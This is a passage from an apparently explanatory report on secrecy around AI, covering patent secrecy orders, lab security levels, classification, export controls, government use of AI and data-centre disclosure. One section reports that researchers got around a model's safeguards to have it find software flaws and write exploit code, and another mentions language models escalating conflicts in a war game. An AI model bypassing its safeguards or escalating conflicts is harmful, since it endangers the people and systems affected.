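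The drop was largest for small companies, at about 67 points for those with fewer than 20 patents before 1940. Gross found no clear effect on companies with contracts in the government's wartime research programme, perhaps because they had a customer for inventions they couldn't sell to anyone else.

Patents could have fallen because companies kept their inventions as trade secrets, rather than because they invented less. Gross doubts that trade secrecy explains most of the fall, because large companies, which can switch to it more easily, did not show a larger drop in patents than smaller ones.

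Gross then asked whether secrecy had kept other people from building on the inventions, which economists often measure by counting how many later patents cite an earlier one. He compared inventions that had been secret for different lengths of time. Most orders ended on the same day, so an application from 1940 had usually been secret for years and one from 1945 for only a few months. Comparing secret inventions with ordinary patents would have been misleading, because officials had picked out the more important inventions, and these eventually received more citations.

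Among patents from companies outside the government's research programme, suppressed inventions from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than those from 1940, after Gross adjusted for general differences between years. The gap appeared mainly in citations from inventions filed three or four years later, and then faded. Gross concludes that secrecy prevented a generation of follow-on inventions, but that researchers did not permanently forget the ideas. He found no such effect for government contractors, some of whom had permission to share secret work with each other.

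Secrecy also kept products off the market. Gross searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for chemical terms that first appeared in the titles of wartime patents. About 10% of the terms from ordinary patents turned up in the catalogues. Almost none of the terms from secret patents were in the 1944 and 1946 catalogues, but by 1949 there was no significant difference between the two groups.

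The orders seem to have kept information out of print. New technical terms from secret patents became noticeably more common in other patents and in books from 1945, as the orders were ending. Terms from patents that officials had reviewed but not suppressed showed no such jump in books. However, the government was also classifying military research and controlling what scientists published, so the patent orders were probably not the only reason for this pattern. Word use in books also doesn't measure what was leaked by spies, who passed American atomic secrets to the Soviet Union during the same years.

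De Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2023), in *Do Patents Enable Disclosure?*, found a larger effect in peacetime. They studied patents that inventors had applied for between 1982 and 2000 and that the government had kept secret for a time. Because nobody can cite a patent while it is secret, the researchers looked at the older patents on which the secret inventions had built.

De Rassenfosse and colleagues compared 505 older patents whose improvements the government had kept secret for more than three years with 1,244 whose improvements it had not. They matched the two groups by technology, year, whether the owner was American and the number of citations before the order. For example, two antenna patents from 1984 might have been cited equally often until 1988, when someone improved on the first and received a secrecy order, while someone else improved on the second and published normally.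 If published improvements help other inventors, the second antenna should attract more follow-on work from then on.

While the order lasted, the older patents in the secret group received about 1.35 fewer citations on average, a reduction of 41%. The shortfall was 45% when the researchers included the five years after publication, so inventors did not quickly make up the difference. A statistical method better suited to citation counts gave smaller estimates of 29% and 33%.

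Several checks support the result. Orders lasting less than a year made no measurable difference. This is expected, because the patent office at the time published applications only when it granted patents, which usually took about two years. The researchers also found fewer patents with similar wording, which suggests that the effect isn't only due to how people cite. The drop was larger among companies without defence contracts than among those with them, so defence companies switching to trade secrets cannot explain all of it.

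Still, the matching can't rule out every hidden difference between the two groups. The study also includes only inventions that the government eventually released. Those the government considers most dangerous may still be secret, and no one can say whether suppressing them had a larger or smaller effect.

A change in American law let researchers test the opposite policy, earlier disclosure. Until 2000, the patent office published applications only when it granted them. It then began to publish most of them 18 months after filing, as European offices already did. Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2023), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, compared American patents with European patents on the same inventions, because the European rules had not changed. The new American rule brought publication forward by about two years for most patents.

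Afterwards, the American patents were cited more often and sooner. Applicants were less likely to abandon their applications, and very similar patents overlapped less, which suggests that fewer companies were wasting money on what a competitor had already invented. Companies in fields where patents had been slow to appear also spent more on research. A company facing delays one standard deviation longer than average raised its spending by about 4%.

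This study isolates the effect of publication better than the other two. Under a secrecy order, the inventor loses the patent, can't discuss the work and often can't sell the product, whereas the 18-month rule left patent rights in place and changed only the date when people could read the application. The study is therefore good evidence that publication itself matters, even when the product is already on sale.

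All three studies found that secrecy slows down the people who would have built on an invention. This hurts the country when it keeps an American company from developing a better antenna, but the purpose of secrecy orders is to keep a hostile army from developing one. Researchers cannot tell from citation counts how much of each effect the orders had.

### What an order could do to AI

A secrecy order can apply only to an invention for which someone has filed a patent application. American law treats nuclear weapons information, by contrast, as secret from the moment it exists. Heron's makers have good commercial reasons to keep their method a trade secret, and if they do, the patent office will never screen it. The same is true of the model's weights, its training data and the company's records of safety incidents.

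The Act may even make AI companies less likely to tell the government what they have invented because, as Gross notes, they could avoid patents to escape the risk of an order. The government would then lose its early look at the invention, and there would be no published application for the public to read after 18 months.

AI researchers also tend to publish first and apply for patents later. American law generally gives inventors a one-year grace period to file after they disclose an invention, and Nestor argues that Congress weakened secrecy orders when it broadened this grace period in a reform that took effect in 2013. A secrecy order cannot recall a paper that thousands of people have downloaded. *Scientific American* described RSA, a widely used encryption method, in August 1977. Its inventors applied for a patent that December, too late for a secrecy order to hide the method.

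A new training method would be hard to contain even with a prompt secrecy order. The order binds the applicant and others who know about the invention, but not a researcher in Beijing or London who later has the same idea. A competitor can publish a comparable method within months, as happened with OpenAI's o1, and the order would leave the original inventor with no patent to enforce.

An order might work better on a specialised military use of AI, such as software that picks out targets from radar signals. The developer would probably already have a government contract, and few outsiders would have the data to reproduce the work. Some existing orders may well cover such software.

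The public can't count the secrecy orders on AI inventions. The patent office publishes the number of orders, their type and the agency that requested them, but not the technology. The list that screeners use to refer applications to defence agencies is classified, so the public can't see which AI inventions they send. The NSA requested two orders in 2024 after requesting none in the previous four years, but the figures don't show whether either involved AI. The public statistics therefore can't confirm or rule out that the government has suppressed a patent on AI software or chips.

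A recent dispute about AI patents concerns a different programme, so it is not evidence about secrecy orders. Martin (2025), a Justice Department official, wrote to the head of the patent office about an alleged scheme to secretly flag applications and stop them from becoming patents, and asked particularly about those involving AI. He said that the office had restarted its Sensitive Application Warning System in 2021, six years after abolishing it.

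The original system required examiners to scrutinize certain applications more closely, such as those for miracle cures. It could delay a patent, but it didn't bar inventors from discussing their inventions. It is unclear whether anyone restarted it. According to Bloomberg Law's *DOJ ‘Weaponization’ Leader Sought Info on Patent Office Program* (2025), a presentation about a study of large families of overlapping patents prompted the letter. A patent lawyer who helped expose the original system saw some grounds for suspicion but no proof, while the head of a public-interest group said it was preposterous to call such quality checks illegal.

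The economic studies are more relevant to AI than the Act itself, though their percentages don't apply directly. The inventions studied by Gross and by de Rassenfosse and colleagues were kept secret for years, whereas rivals can still learn from an AI model that is on sale and from the people who made it. So commercial secrecy in AI probably holds back follow-on work less than a secrecy order would.

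De Rassenfosse and colleagues also found that secrecy led to a small, statistically insignificant drop in citations among nearby inventors, and a much clearer drop among distant ones. They explain that people who work near each other pick up ideas without reading patents. This fits what is known about AI companies in California, whose employees change jobs and exchange gossip. If the pattern holds there, secrecy slows nearby rivals less than it slows distant universities.

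None of the three studies measured how secrecy affects regulators, hospitals or anyone else who has to prepare for a technology rather than improve it. Secrecy probably harms these groups at least as much as it harms distant inventors. If Heron's makers applied to patent a way of finding flaws in hospital software and received a general secrecy order, a few defence officials would know about the method and the company could probably keep using it internally, but the company could not warn the hospitals without permission.

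Congress could extend the Act to cover more of AI. In 2012, at Congress's request, the patent office considered whether to suppress applications for "economic security", so that foreign competitors could not exploit new American inventions, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Patent Office Weighs Patent Secrecy for "Economic Security"* reported. Such a test could cover almost any valuable AI method, though the test in force is still harm to national security. Business and legal groups objected that an economic test would deprive American inventors of technical information and drive research away from the patent system. Gross found that officials discussing in August 1945 whether to keep secrecy orders in peacetime had a similar worry, that inventors would stop applying for patents.

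## Security secrecy and state classification

Secrecy orders apply only to inventions that someone tries to patent. Companies have to guard everything else themselves, and governments can add classification and export controls. These measures are meant to stop foreign spies and criminals, but they can also prevent a country's own people from noticing problems.

### Weights and methods

Suppose Heron has a trillion weights of one byte each, so the whole file is one terabyte. The company can keep it on a few guarded servers and limit how fast data leaves them. At one megabyte a second, a thief would need more than 11 days to copy the file, which gives the security team time to notice. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had begun to limit outgoing data in this way.

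That kind of limit does not protect an algorithmic secret, because a researcher can leave with the idea in her head. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that a method may exist in code, documents, messages and people's memories at the same time. They list 44 ways to steal a method. The 20 specialists they consulted worried most about those that rely on people, such as bribery, job candidates planted by a foreign government, and employees who talk too freely.

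Stolen weights are immediately useful to anyone with enough chips to run the model. A stolen training method is of little use to a thief who can't train a large model, but a thief who can may use it to improve every later model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A criminal gang would therefore probably prefer Heron's weights, while a state with its own AI industry might prefer the training method.

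### RAND's five security levels

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out five security levels in an earlier RAND report, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Each level describes the defences a company would need against a stronger class of attacker than the one before. The 2026 report applies the same scale to methods and adds measures at every level.

| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Examples of added measures for methods |
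|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Software that detects intruders |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Teams share sensitive research only with those who need it |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Formal compartments, monitoring of staff behaviour, no personal devices for research |
| 4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations | Separate encryption for each compartment, travel limits, staff report their relationships |
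| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Isolated and shielded buildings, government-style vetting, no remote work, possibly housing on site |

These levels rest on expert judgement, so meeting level 4 does not guarantee that a company can stop a state. Even for level 5, RAND claims only that the defences could plausibly stop most top-priority operations.

Belfield (2024) wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that no company yet met level 3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a more recent blog article, puts the frontier companies at roughly that level. If both are right, companies have improved but remain exposed to foreign intelligence services. Outsiders can't easily check this, since a company that described its defences in detail would help attackers. A standard for level 5 is only now being developed, in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*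 (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026).

### What compartmentalisation does to the people inside

Compartmentalisation means dividing secret work so that each employee knows only what her job requires. RAND considers it the most important defence for methods, and gives the example of a researcher who chooses training data and needs to know how a new training method responds to different data mixtures.

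In a company without compartments, a colleague shares a method with a researcher by pasting the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At level 2, the team leader sends her a summary instead. At level 3, the software also logs the transfer and raises an alert because nobody has sent material between those two groups before. At level 5, she doesn't know who works on the method. Two people in its compartment write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and someone carries it to her building on a storage device.

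A spy who recruits her at that point learns little beyond her own work. But she also has to rely on a summary she can't check. If the new method made the model more likely to deceive its users, only the people in its compartment could find out, and they might be looking only at how much computing power it saved.

Secrecy nearly caused a disaster in the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Workers at Oak Ridge in Tennessee purified uranium without knowing what it was for. The physicist Richard Feynman later recalled that a colleague visiting from the Los Alamos laboratory saw them handling uranium in water and realised they could accidentally set off a nuclear reaction. The plant's staff didn't know that water greatly reduces the amount of uranium needed for one. The army let Feynman explain the danger only after Los Alamos said it would not otherwise take responsibility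 for the plant's safety.

Strict security can also discourage employees who do notice a problem from speaking up. At level 4, RAND's measures include reviews of publications, rules on social media and documents with a hidden mark for each recipient. The marks can be used to identify employees who share documents with a journalist as a warning, as well as spies. RAND also recommends protected channels for whistleblowers from level 2 upwards, so a company can in principle combine strict security with a safe way to report problems. But those channels are much less useful to someone who has seen only a fragment of the evidence.

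Elected overseers, like company directors, depend on the people they oversee to tell them what is happening, and they can't ask about a project they have never heard of. In 1943, during the Second World War, Senator Harry Truman was leading an inquiry into waste in military spending and began to ask about a huge plant in Washington State. The Secretary of War asked him to stop, and he agreed. Truman learned the details of the atomic bomb project only after he became president in April 1945. Soviet spies had been reporting on it for years by then.

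Secrecy deprives university researchers of papers and conversations that might help them spot a fault. A company could partly make up for this by letting a few safety reviewers look into every compartment. However, they would be ideal targets for spies, and level 5, the strictest level of RAND's scheme, would let nobody work across the most sensitive compartments. A company adopting level 5 would therefore have to drop that rule or do without reviewers who can see everything.

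The RAND study gives more guidance on stopping spies than on this trade-off. Of its 20 participants, only one had expertise in AI research and only one in AI safety. They mostly agreed that strong security measures would work but be costly, and disagreed about whether the secrets were worth the cost. Intelligence veterans tended to think shielded buildings were essential, while some specialists in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that they were.

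### Classification and "born secret"

Governments classify information by labelling it secret and punishing people who disclose it without permission. American officials use three levels (confidential, secret and top secret), depending on how much damage they expect disclosure to cause. Under rules that President Obama set in 2009, they can classify only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. They could classify the results of testing Heron for a military agency, but generally not a training method that Heron's makers developed with their own money.

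The rules forbid officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment. The public has trouble enforcing this because people would have to see a document to know that an official had classified it for the wrong reason.

Nuclear weapons information follows a stricter rule. Under the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954, all information about how to design, make or use nuclear weapons is automatically secret unless officials release it. Lawyers call such information "born secret", and the government has argued that the rule covers even information that a private citizen works out from public sources.

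In 1979, *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works by Howard Morland, a journalist without a security clearance. Morland had pieced the design together from public sources, interviews and visits to weapons factories. He wanted to show that secrecy was keeping voters out of decisions about nuclear weapons.

The government sued, and in March a federal judge barred the magazine from publishing. Some of the evidence was secret. The magazine's lawyers received clearances to read it but couldn't freely discuss it with their clients, who had refused clearances because these would have restricted what they could publish.

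The secret then came out in other ways. A researcher found a report containing sensitive bomb-design information on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, where officials had placed it by mistake. In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter from an amateur researcher with much of the same information as Morland's article. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published in November. No appeals court decided whether the government can constitutionally apply the born-secret rule to a private citizen.

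The injunction kept the article from American readers for about six months. The Soviet Union, Britain, China and France had already tested hydrogen bombs, so they had little to learn from it. The best argument for the injunction is that the article might have helped a country still trying to build one, but Morland's success suggests that a determined foreign government could have repeated his research.

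The born-secret rule already affects AI testing. A company can't freely check whether its model gives correct instructions for building a nuclear weapon, because the correct answers are secret. Anthropic has therefore let the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for American warheads, test its models in a classified setting. The secrecy is justified in this case, because the test questions could help a weapons programme if the public could read them.

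Extending the rule to AI research itself would be a much bigger step. The investor Marc Andreessen said in 2024 that Biden administration officials had told him they could classify the mathematics behind AI, as the government had once classified parts of physics. He didn't name the officials, and the administration never publicly proposed such a law.

The born-secret rule for nuclear weapons information would be a poor fit for AI. Much of the early knowledge about nuclear weapons came from government laboratories, and most of it had few civilian uses. AI methods come mainly from companies and universities in many countries, and a method that improves a weapon may also improve a medical tool. An American born-secret rule for AI would stop American scientists from publishing and checking one another's work but, like a secrecy order, wouldn't bind researchers abroad.

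### Export controls on knowledge and models

Export controls were designed for goods that cross borders, but American law also applies them to knowledge. If a company shows controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". If the government put Heron's training method under export control, the company might need a licence before explaining it to a Chinese engineer in its California office.

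Export controls generally don't cover information that is already public, or basic research that scientists intend to publish. A company that lets everyone download a model's weights may therefore face fewer restrictions than one that shares them with a single foreign partner.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. The Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). By then the administration had used export controls more aggressively, against two models already in use.

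Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. On the evening of 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. The company couldn't check customers' nationalities quickly enough, so it shut off both models for everyone.

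The order's legal basis was unusual. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had never treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or code, as controlled technology. The department had also said in three advisory opinions since 2009 that letting someone use software over the internet is not an export, provided the software's code and technology stay where they are. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the government had exceeded its authority.

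The department cited the risk that foreign military intelligence services would use the models. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave this concern some basis, but says that requiring a licence for every foreigner in the world on that ground is unprecedented.

The public learned little about the government's reasons. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and officials described the evidence only verbally. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that researchers at Amazon had got around some of the safeguards and had prompted the model to find software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

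Anthropic tested eight other models, most of them less capable, and said all eight could write the same demonstration. This suggests the bypass gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. But Anthropic wanted its product back on sale, and readers had no comparable government account to check its claims against.

The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to customers the next day. Before then, Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that 18 days had passed since Fable 5 was withdrawn. Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often.

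The order reduced the chance that a foreign intelligence service would misuse the models during those weeks. It didn't hide how Anthropic had built them, and it couldn't take back what users had already learned. At home, it took the models away from ordinary customers, from outside researchers who might have found other faults, and for two weeks from partners who were using Mythos 5 to defend computer systems. Unlike most secrecy, it lengthened the access lag but not the disclosure lag, because people already knew the models existed.

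The order may also have slowed Anthropic's internal work, since it barred foreign employees too. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post on the AI Futures Notes blog, acknowledges this but warns that, in general, if a government delays public release and lets development continue, the models inside companies move further ahead of anything outsiders can examine.

Anthropic promised afterwards to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and to share its reports on misuse with officials before publishing them. These commitments should help officials judge the next bypass better. They don't give the public any more information, and the White House has not published its framework for testing models before release.

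### AI in diplomacy and defence

Governments also disclose little about their own use of AI. Pozniak and Sania (2026) argue in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* that the most consequential uses of AI in foreign policy are the least visible. Governments have strategic reasons to hide which tasks they give to AI, which models they use and how they test them. The companies that supply the models have commercial reasons to say little about failures. People in other countries may be harmed by a mistake but cannot vote against the government responsible.

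A model's judgment on foreign policy would be hard to test even without secrecy. An evaluator can check whether a model solved an equation, but experts may disagree for decades about whether a country should have accepted a treaty. A government can't safely experiment with a model during a real crisis, and a good test result may no longer hold once the supplier updates the model.

To measure how much public testing exists, Pozniak and Sania screened the titles and abstracts of nearly 80,000 records from 2018 to April 2026 and found just 12 papers on evaluating AI for foreign policy. The search may have missed some relevant work, but it is good evidence that outsiders have tested very little. It doesn't show how much governments have tested in secret, because it couldn't find classified tests.

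Defenders of this secrecy reply that adversaries would exploit any weakness an evaluator published. Suppose a trade ministry uses Heron to prepare for negotiations, and an evaluator finds that Heron recommends larger concessions as a deadline approaches. If she publishes this, the other side will wait until the deadline is close. Pozniak and Sania accept that counterparts can exploit such flaws, and warn that several ministries or allies may have the same flaw because they buy from the same few suppliers.

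The reply is strongest for systems that only one government has, such as a model trained on classified military data, and weaker for commercial models. A foreign ministry can subscribe to Heron, run thousands of practice negotiations and find the weakness on its own. Secrecy then mainly hides it from the other governments that rely on Heron. Researchers can also study commercial models without revealing what any government does with them. In a 2024 experiment, Rivera and colleagues had five language models run imaginary countries in a war game, and all five showed some tendency to escalate conflicts.

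Some kinds of testing and disclosure avoid most of the danger. Pozniak and Sania suggest testing systems on invented scenarios that contain no classified information, letting outsiders examine them in secure facilities, and publishing system cards with the sensitive parts removed. The public could then learn what kinds of tasks a ministry gives to AI, who tested the system and whether it passed, while the details of any failure stayed secret.

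In 1983 Congress created an office in the Pentagon to test new weapons systems independently of the people who buy them. The office sends classified reports to Congress and publishes an annual summary. An office like this could examine military AI without revealing to adversaries how to defeat it, but in May 2025 the Defense Secretary cut the Pentagon office's staff by about half.

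## Secrecy about chips and data centres

A government can hide which AI models it uses, but the models still have to run on chips in a building somewhere. The largest buildings use as much electricity as a city, yet companies and local governments keep much about them secret. Outsiders have found ways to estimate some of the hidden information.

### Why forecasters want to know about hardware

The amount of computing in a training run depends on the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. Nvidia's H100, which analysts often use as a yardstick, can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ simple operations a second. If Heron's makers ran 100,000 of them for 90 days at 40% of full speed, the training run would use about 6 × 10²⁶ operations. Someone who knows how many chips the company will have next year can therefore roughly estimate the most computing that could go into training its next model.

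The company also needs chips to run the finished model. If eight H100s could run 50 copies of Heron at once, 100,000 H100s could run 625,000. That number matters to anyone estimating how much human work Heron could take over.

Companies withhold several facts that would help with such estimates:

- Chip designs and yields. The yield is the share of a factory's chips that work, and it affects how many the maker can sell. Outsiders have to infer a manufacturer's output from other evidence. The research organisation Epoch AI, for instance, estimates Huawei's from the supply of the fast memory that its chips need.
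- Purchase and rental contracts. AI companies rent much of their computing power from firms such as Oracle and Amazon, often on secret terms.
- The power and water that a site will use.
- The name of the tenant, which may differ from the company that owns the land or the chips.
- The computing power spent on a particular model.

### Google's in-house chip

Google built its own AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), in what *Google supercharges machine learning tasks with TPU custom chip* (Jouppi, 2016) called a "stealthy project". Jouppi, a Google engineer, announced the chip on 18 May 2016. By then, Google had been using TPUs in its data centres for over a year, according to Electronic Design's *Google Builds Custom Processors for Machine Learning*.

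Outsiders had some hints. Google had been quietly hiring chip designers for years, and The Register's *CONFIRMED* (2016) described its chip project as "long-rumoured". But outsiders couldn't learn from the rumours how fast the chip was or how widely Google used it.

Google's TPU chip had already helped AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in March 2016. Google revealed two months later that the chip had been AlphaGo's "secret sauce", according to Data Center Knowledge's *Google Has Built Its Own Custom Chip for AI Servers* (2016). DeepMind's paper on AlphaGo that January had described a version running on ordinary processors and graphics chips, so readers could not have learned from it what hardware the program would use in the match.

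When Google announced the TPU, it claimed that the chip did about ten times as much work per watt as other chips, but it did not release a detailed study until April 2017. On Google's own tasks, the TPU was 15 to 30 times faster than the chips it was compared with, though Data Center Dynamics pointed out that these were not the newest on the market. The delay in disclosure was therefore over a year for the chip's existence and around two years for its measured performance.

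Google's secrecy about its first TPU probably did the public little harm, because the chip only ran models that were already trained, so the secret mostly concerned how cheaply Google could run AI. A similar secret would matter more now that Google trains its frontier models on its own chips, because forecasters could badly underestimate what the company can build.

### Project Blue

In 2023 Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, was considering a site near Tucson, Arizona, for a development that officials called Project Blue. The procurement director of Pima County, which includes Tucson, signed a confidentiality agreement with the company. According to the Arizona Daily Star, the county promised to keep Amazon's name secret for five years or until the project was finished. If someone requested the records under open-records law, the county had to give Amazon ten days' notice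 so that the company could ask a court to block their release. The county signed a second agreement, with other backers of the project, in June 2024.

Some of the officials who would vote on the project knew little more than residents did. Tucson's mayor, Regina Romero, told Arizona Luminaria (2025), a local news site, that she had met the project's leaders in 2023 without learning that they wanted to build a data centre. Matt Heinz, one of the county's five elected supervisors, said he was bound by an agreement he had not known about. Nikki Lee, a city council member, was briefed in May 2025 but could not tell the public what she had learned until July.

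Residents heard almost nothing until late spring 2025. On 17 June the county supervisors voted three to two to rezone 290 acres and sell them to a developer, Beale Infrastructure, before the public knew who would use the buildings. In July the city released figures on the project's expected water and energy use. The same month, Arizona Luminaria published a 2023 county document that the county administrator had released without blacking out Amazon's name. One supervisor who opposed the sale said the project would need 1.3 gigawatts of power and nearly two million gallons of water a day.

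On 6 August the city council voted unanimously not to annex the land, which meant the project could not get city water. Amazon said it had made no commitment to the project, and Beale said no other company was behind it, so the evidence for Amazon's role comes from the county's records.

Earlier disclosure might not have stopped the sale. Rex Scott, who chaired the board of supervisors, said he would vote the same way again, though he added all five members wished they had had more information. Beale switched to a cooling system that uses far less water, and construction was under way by September 2026, according to the Arizona Daily Star's *New 160-acre data center proposed in Sahuarita*.

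The clearest effect of the secrecy was that Tucson had less time to prepare. The city adopted rules for large water users only after the dispute, more than two years after its mayor first heard of the project. Romero said she wished the city "could have been much more prepared". The county must now name the company before a vote, at least 90 days ahead according to Heinz. Two supporters of Project Blue voted for the change.

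### Confidentiality agreements elsewhere

The sociologist Eric Bonds and his research partner found confidentiality agreements in at least 25 of the 31 data-centre projects they surveyed in Virginia, according to WLRN's *NDAs are hiding data center deals, drawing ire from locals* (2026). Such agreements are not always effective. A county official in Pennsylvania told Spotlight PA (2026) that his county's lawyer had called signing one pointless, because state law would make the information public anyway. The official signed, and said the only secret he learned was that Amazon would use the site.

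Developers have some good reasons for secrecy. Saxena (2026), in *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?*, reports that they don't want competing towns to know which properties they are considering, and that engineering plans may contain trade secrets. Developers also cite insider-trading rules, according to Tom's Hardware's *Many talks between data center developers and local governments*. These are reasonable grounds for hiding a tenant's name while a company compares sites, but much weaker grounds for hiding water and power figures from people whose representatives are about to vote.

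Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI promised in 2026 to stop using these agreements with local governments, though OpenAI kept narrow protections for confidential business information. Saxena notes that the promises don't always cover partners and contractors. An OpenAI project in Wisconsin still depends on two agreements that its partners signed with a state agency.

Residents of Cochise County, also in Arizona, learned more before the decision than Tucson's residents had. On 3 November 2026, KJZZ's *Largest data center proposal in Arizona heads to Cochise County* (2026) could identify the applicant only as Tombstone Resources, but it reported that the site would need 6 gigawatts. Within days, *SpaceX proposes massive data center in Southern Arizona* (Migoya, 2026) identified SpaceX as the company behind the plan. The county had scheduled its vote for 9 December, which left residents about a month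 to look into SpaceX's record elsewhere.

### From satellite images to chips

Outsiders can estimate the capacity of a data centre even when its owner says little. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates the capacity of eight buildings in Texas that hold chips owned by Oracle and used by OpenAI. It follows the steps in Epoch AI's *Methodology*.

Epoch AI first uses free, low-resolution satellite images to see when builders clear land and finish roofs. At Abilene, clearing for the first two buildings began around the end of May 2024. It then buys sharper images to examine the equipment outside the buildings. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment is a good guide to how much power the chips can draw. The images of Abilene show rows of chillers with 24 fans each.

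Epoch AI uses the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to estimate how much heat a chiller of that size can remove. It multiplies this figure by the number of chillers and subtracts the heat produced by lighting and power supplies. This gives the IT power, the electricity available to the computing equipment.

Permits and company statements provide a check. The application for an air-quality permit includes blueprints of the first two buildings, and a Texas filing gives an expected completion date for the second. Epoch AI found six sources for each building's total power, including cooling, with figures from 139 to 190 megawatts. It settled on 147 megawatts, of which about 103 is IT power.

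The next step is to estimate the number of chips from the megawatts. Each Nvidia chip in the first building draws about 1.2 kilowatts, or about 2.1 kilowatts including its share of the surrounding equipment. Dividing the building's 103 megawatts of IT power by 2.1 kilowatts gives about 49,000 chips, close to the 50,000 that Epoch AI expected there. Each chip does about two and a half times the work of an H100, so the building is equivalent to about 127,000 H100s. All eight buildings have 824 megawatts of IT power and are equivalent to just over a million H100s.

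In September 2026 Oracle told investors that six of the buildings, with 618 megawatts, were ready. That is exactly 103 megawatts per building. The match is reassuring, but it isn't an independent test of the cooling calculation, because the site's developer, Crusoe, had already reported that figure.

For most sites, Epoch AI has less evidence. It says about 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If it estimates 800 megawatts for a site, the true figure will usually be between about 570 and 1,120. Mistaking one kind of cooling equipment for another can cause a larger error. Epoch AI once calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, and realised that this was too much for a building of that size.

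Colossus 2, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis, offers a better test of outside estimates. In August 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 119 chillers there and estimated that they could cool about 200 megawatts, enough for roughly 110,000 chips. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* reports that SpaceX later gave almost the same figures in a stock-market filing, about 110,000 chips and 210 megawatts. Satellite images can also help outsiders spot exaggeration. In January 2026 Tom's Hardware reported that such images showed only 350 megawatts of cooling at Colossus 2, which Elon Musk had claimed was a 1-gigawatt site.

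The method also works in countries where companies and officials disclose less. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates 170 megawatts for a site in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI judged that buildings there were operating because it saw parked cars, signs of moving fans, and water vapour above the cooling towers. Such estimates help outsiders judge how well American export controls on chips are working.

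Epoch AI's database of data centres is still missing many sites. Epoch AI estimates that it covers 45% of the world's AI computing power, but the true share could be anywhere from 30% to 78%. Small sites are easy to overlook, and so are Amazon's standard buildings, which can hold tens of thousands of chips with no obvious cooling fans outside.

### What the images can't show

A satellite image doesn't show who is using the chips. SpaceX's Colossus 1 originally trained Grok, the company's own AI model, but Anthropic now rents it to train Claude, according to KJZZ's *Planned mega data center in Cochise County revealed as SpaceX's Colossus 3* (2026). The building would look much the same from above whichever company was using it. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists Google DeepMind as the user of a Google site in Nebraska but marks this as speculative.

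The chips are also out of sight, so Epoch AI often has to infer their type from what the owner is likely to have bought. If a company secretly installed chips that did ten times as much work per watt, as Google said its TPU did, the cooling equipment could look the same and the estimate of computing power would be far too low.

Even a perfect count of chips would not reveal how much computing power went into a particular model. If OpenAI used all of Abilene for a 90-day training run at 40% of full speed, the run would take about 6 × 10²⁷ operations. If it used a quarter of the site for 45 days at the same speed, the run would take about 8 × 10²⁶, or one-eighth as much. The company could be using the remaining capacity to serve customers or to run an internal model unknown to outsiders.

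Epoch AI can estimate training computation for only some of the models it tracks. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model it estimated to have used more than 10²⁶ operations. No closed frontier model of 2026 seems to have a well-supported public estimate. Guesses of around 10²⁷ operations circulate online, but outsiders have no figures from the developers to check them against.

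### Is hardware easier to observe than software?

The amount of computing power is easier to observe than a training method, because a large data centre needs land, permits, a power supply and cooling equipment. The first building at Abilene took about 16 months to go from land clearing to full operation. Forecasters could therefore see more computing power coming long before OpenAI could use it, a warning they don't get when a developer keeps a new algorithm secret.

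Satellite images are less useful to people who live near a planned data centre. Tucson residents needed the water and power figures before the county voted, when there was nothing on the site to photograph.

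## Unreleased models and how far they run ahead of public ones

AI companies run some models that are better than anything they sell. Outsiders can find the data centres on satellite images but can't see which models run in them. How far these models are ahead of public ones depends on how long a company keeps a model to itself and how fast its models are improving. Enough evidence now exists to estimate both roughly.

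### Cases with known dates

| Model | Earliest known date | Disclosure lag | Access lag for the public |
|---|---|---|---|
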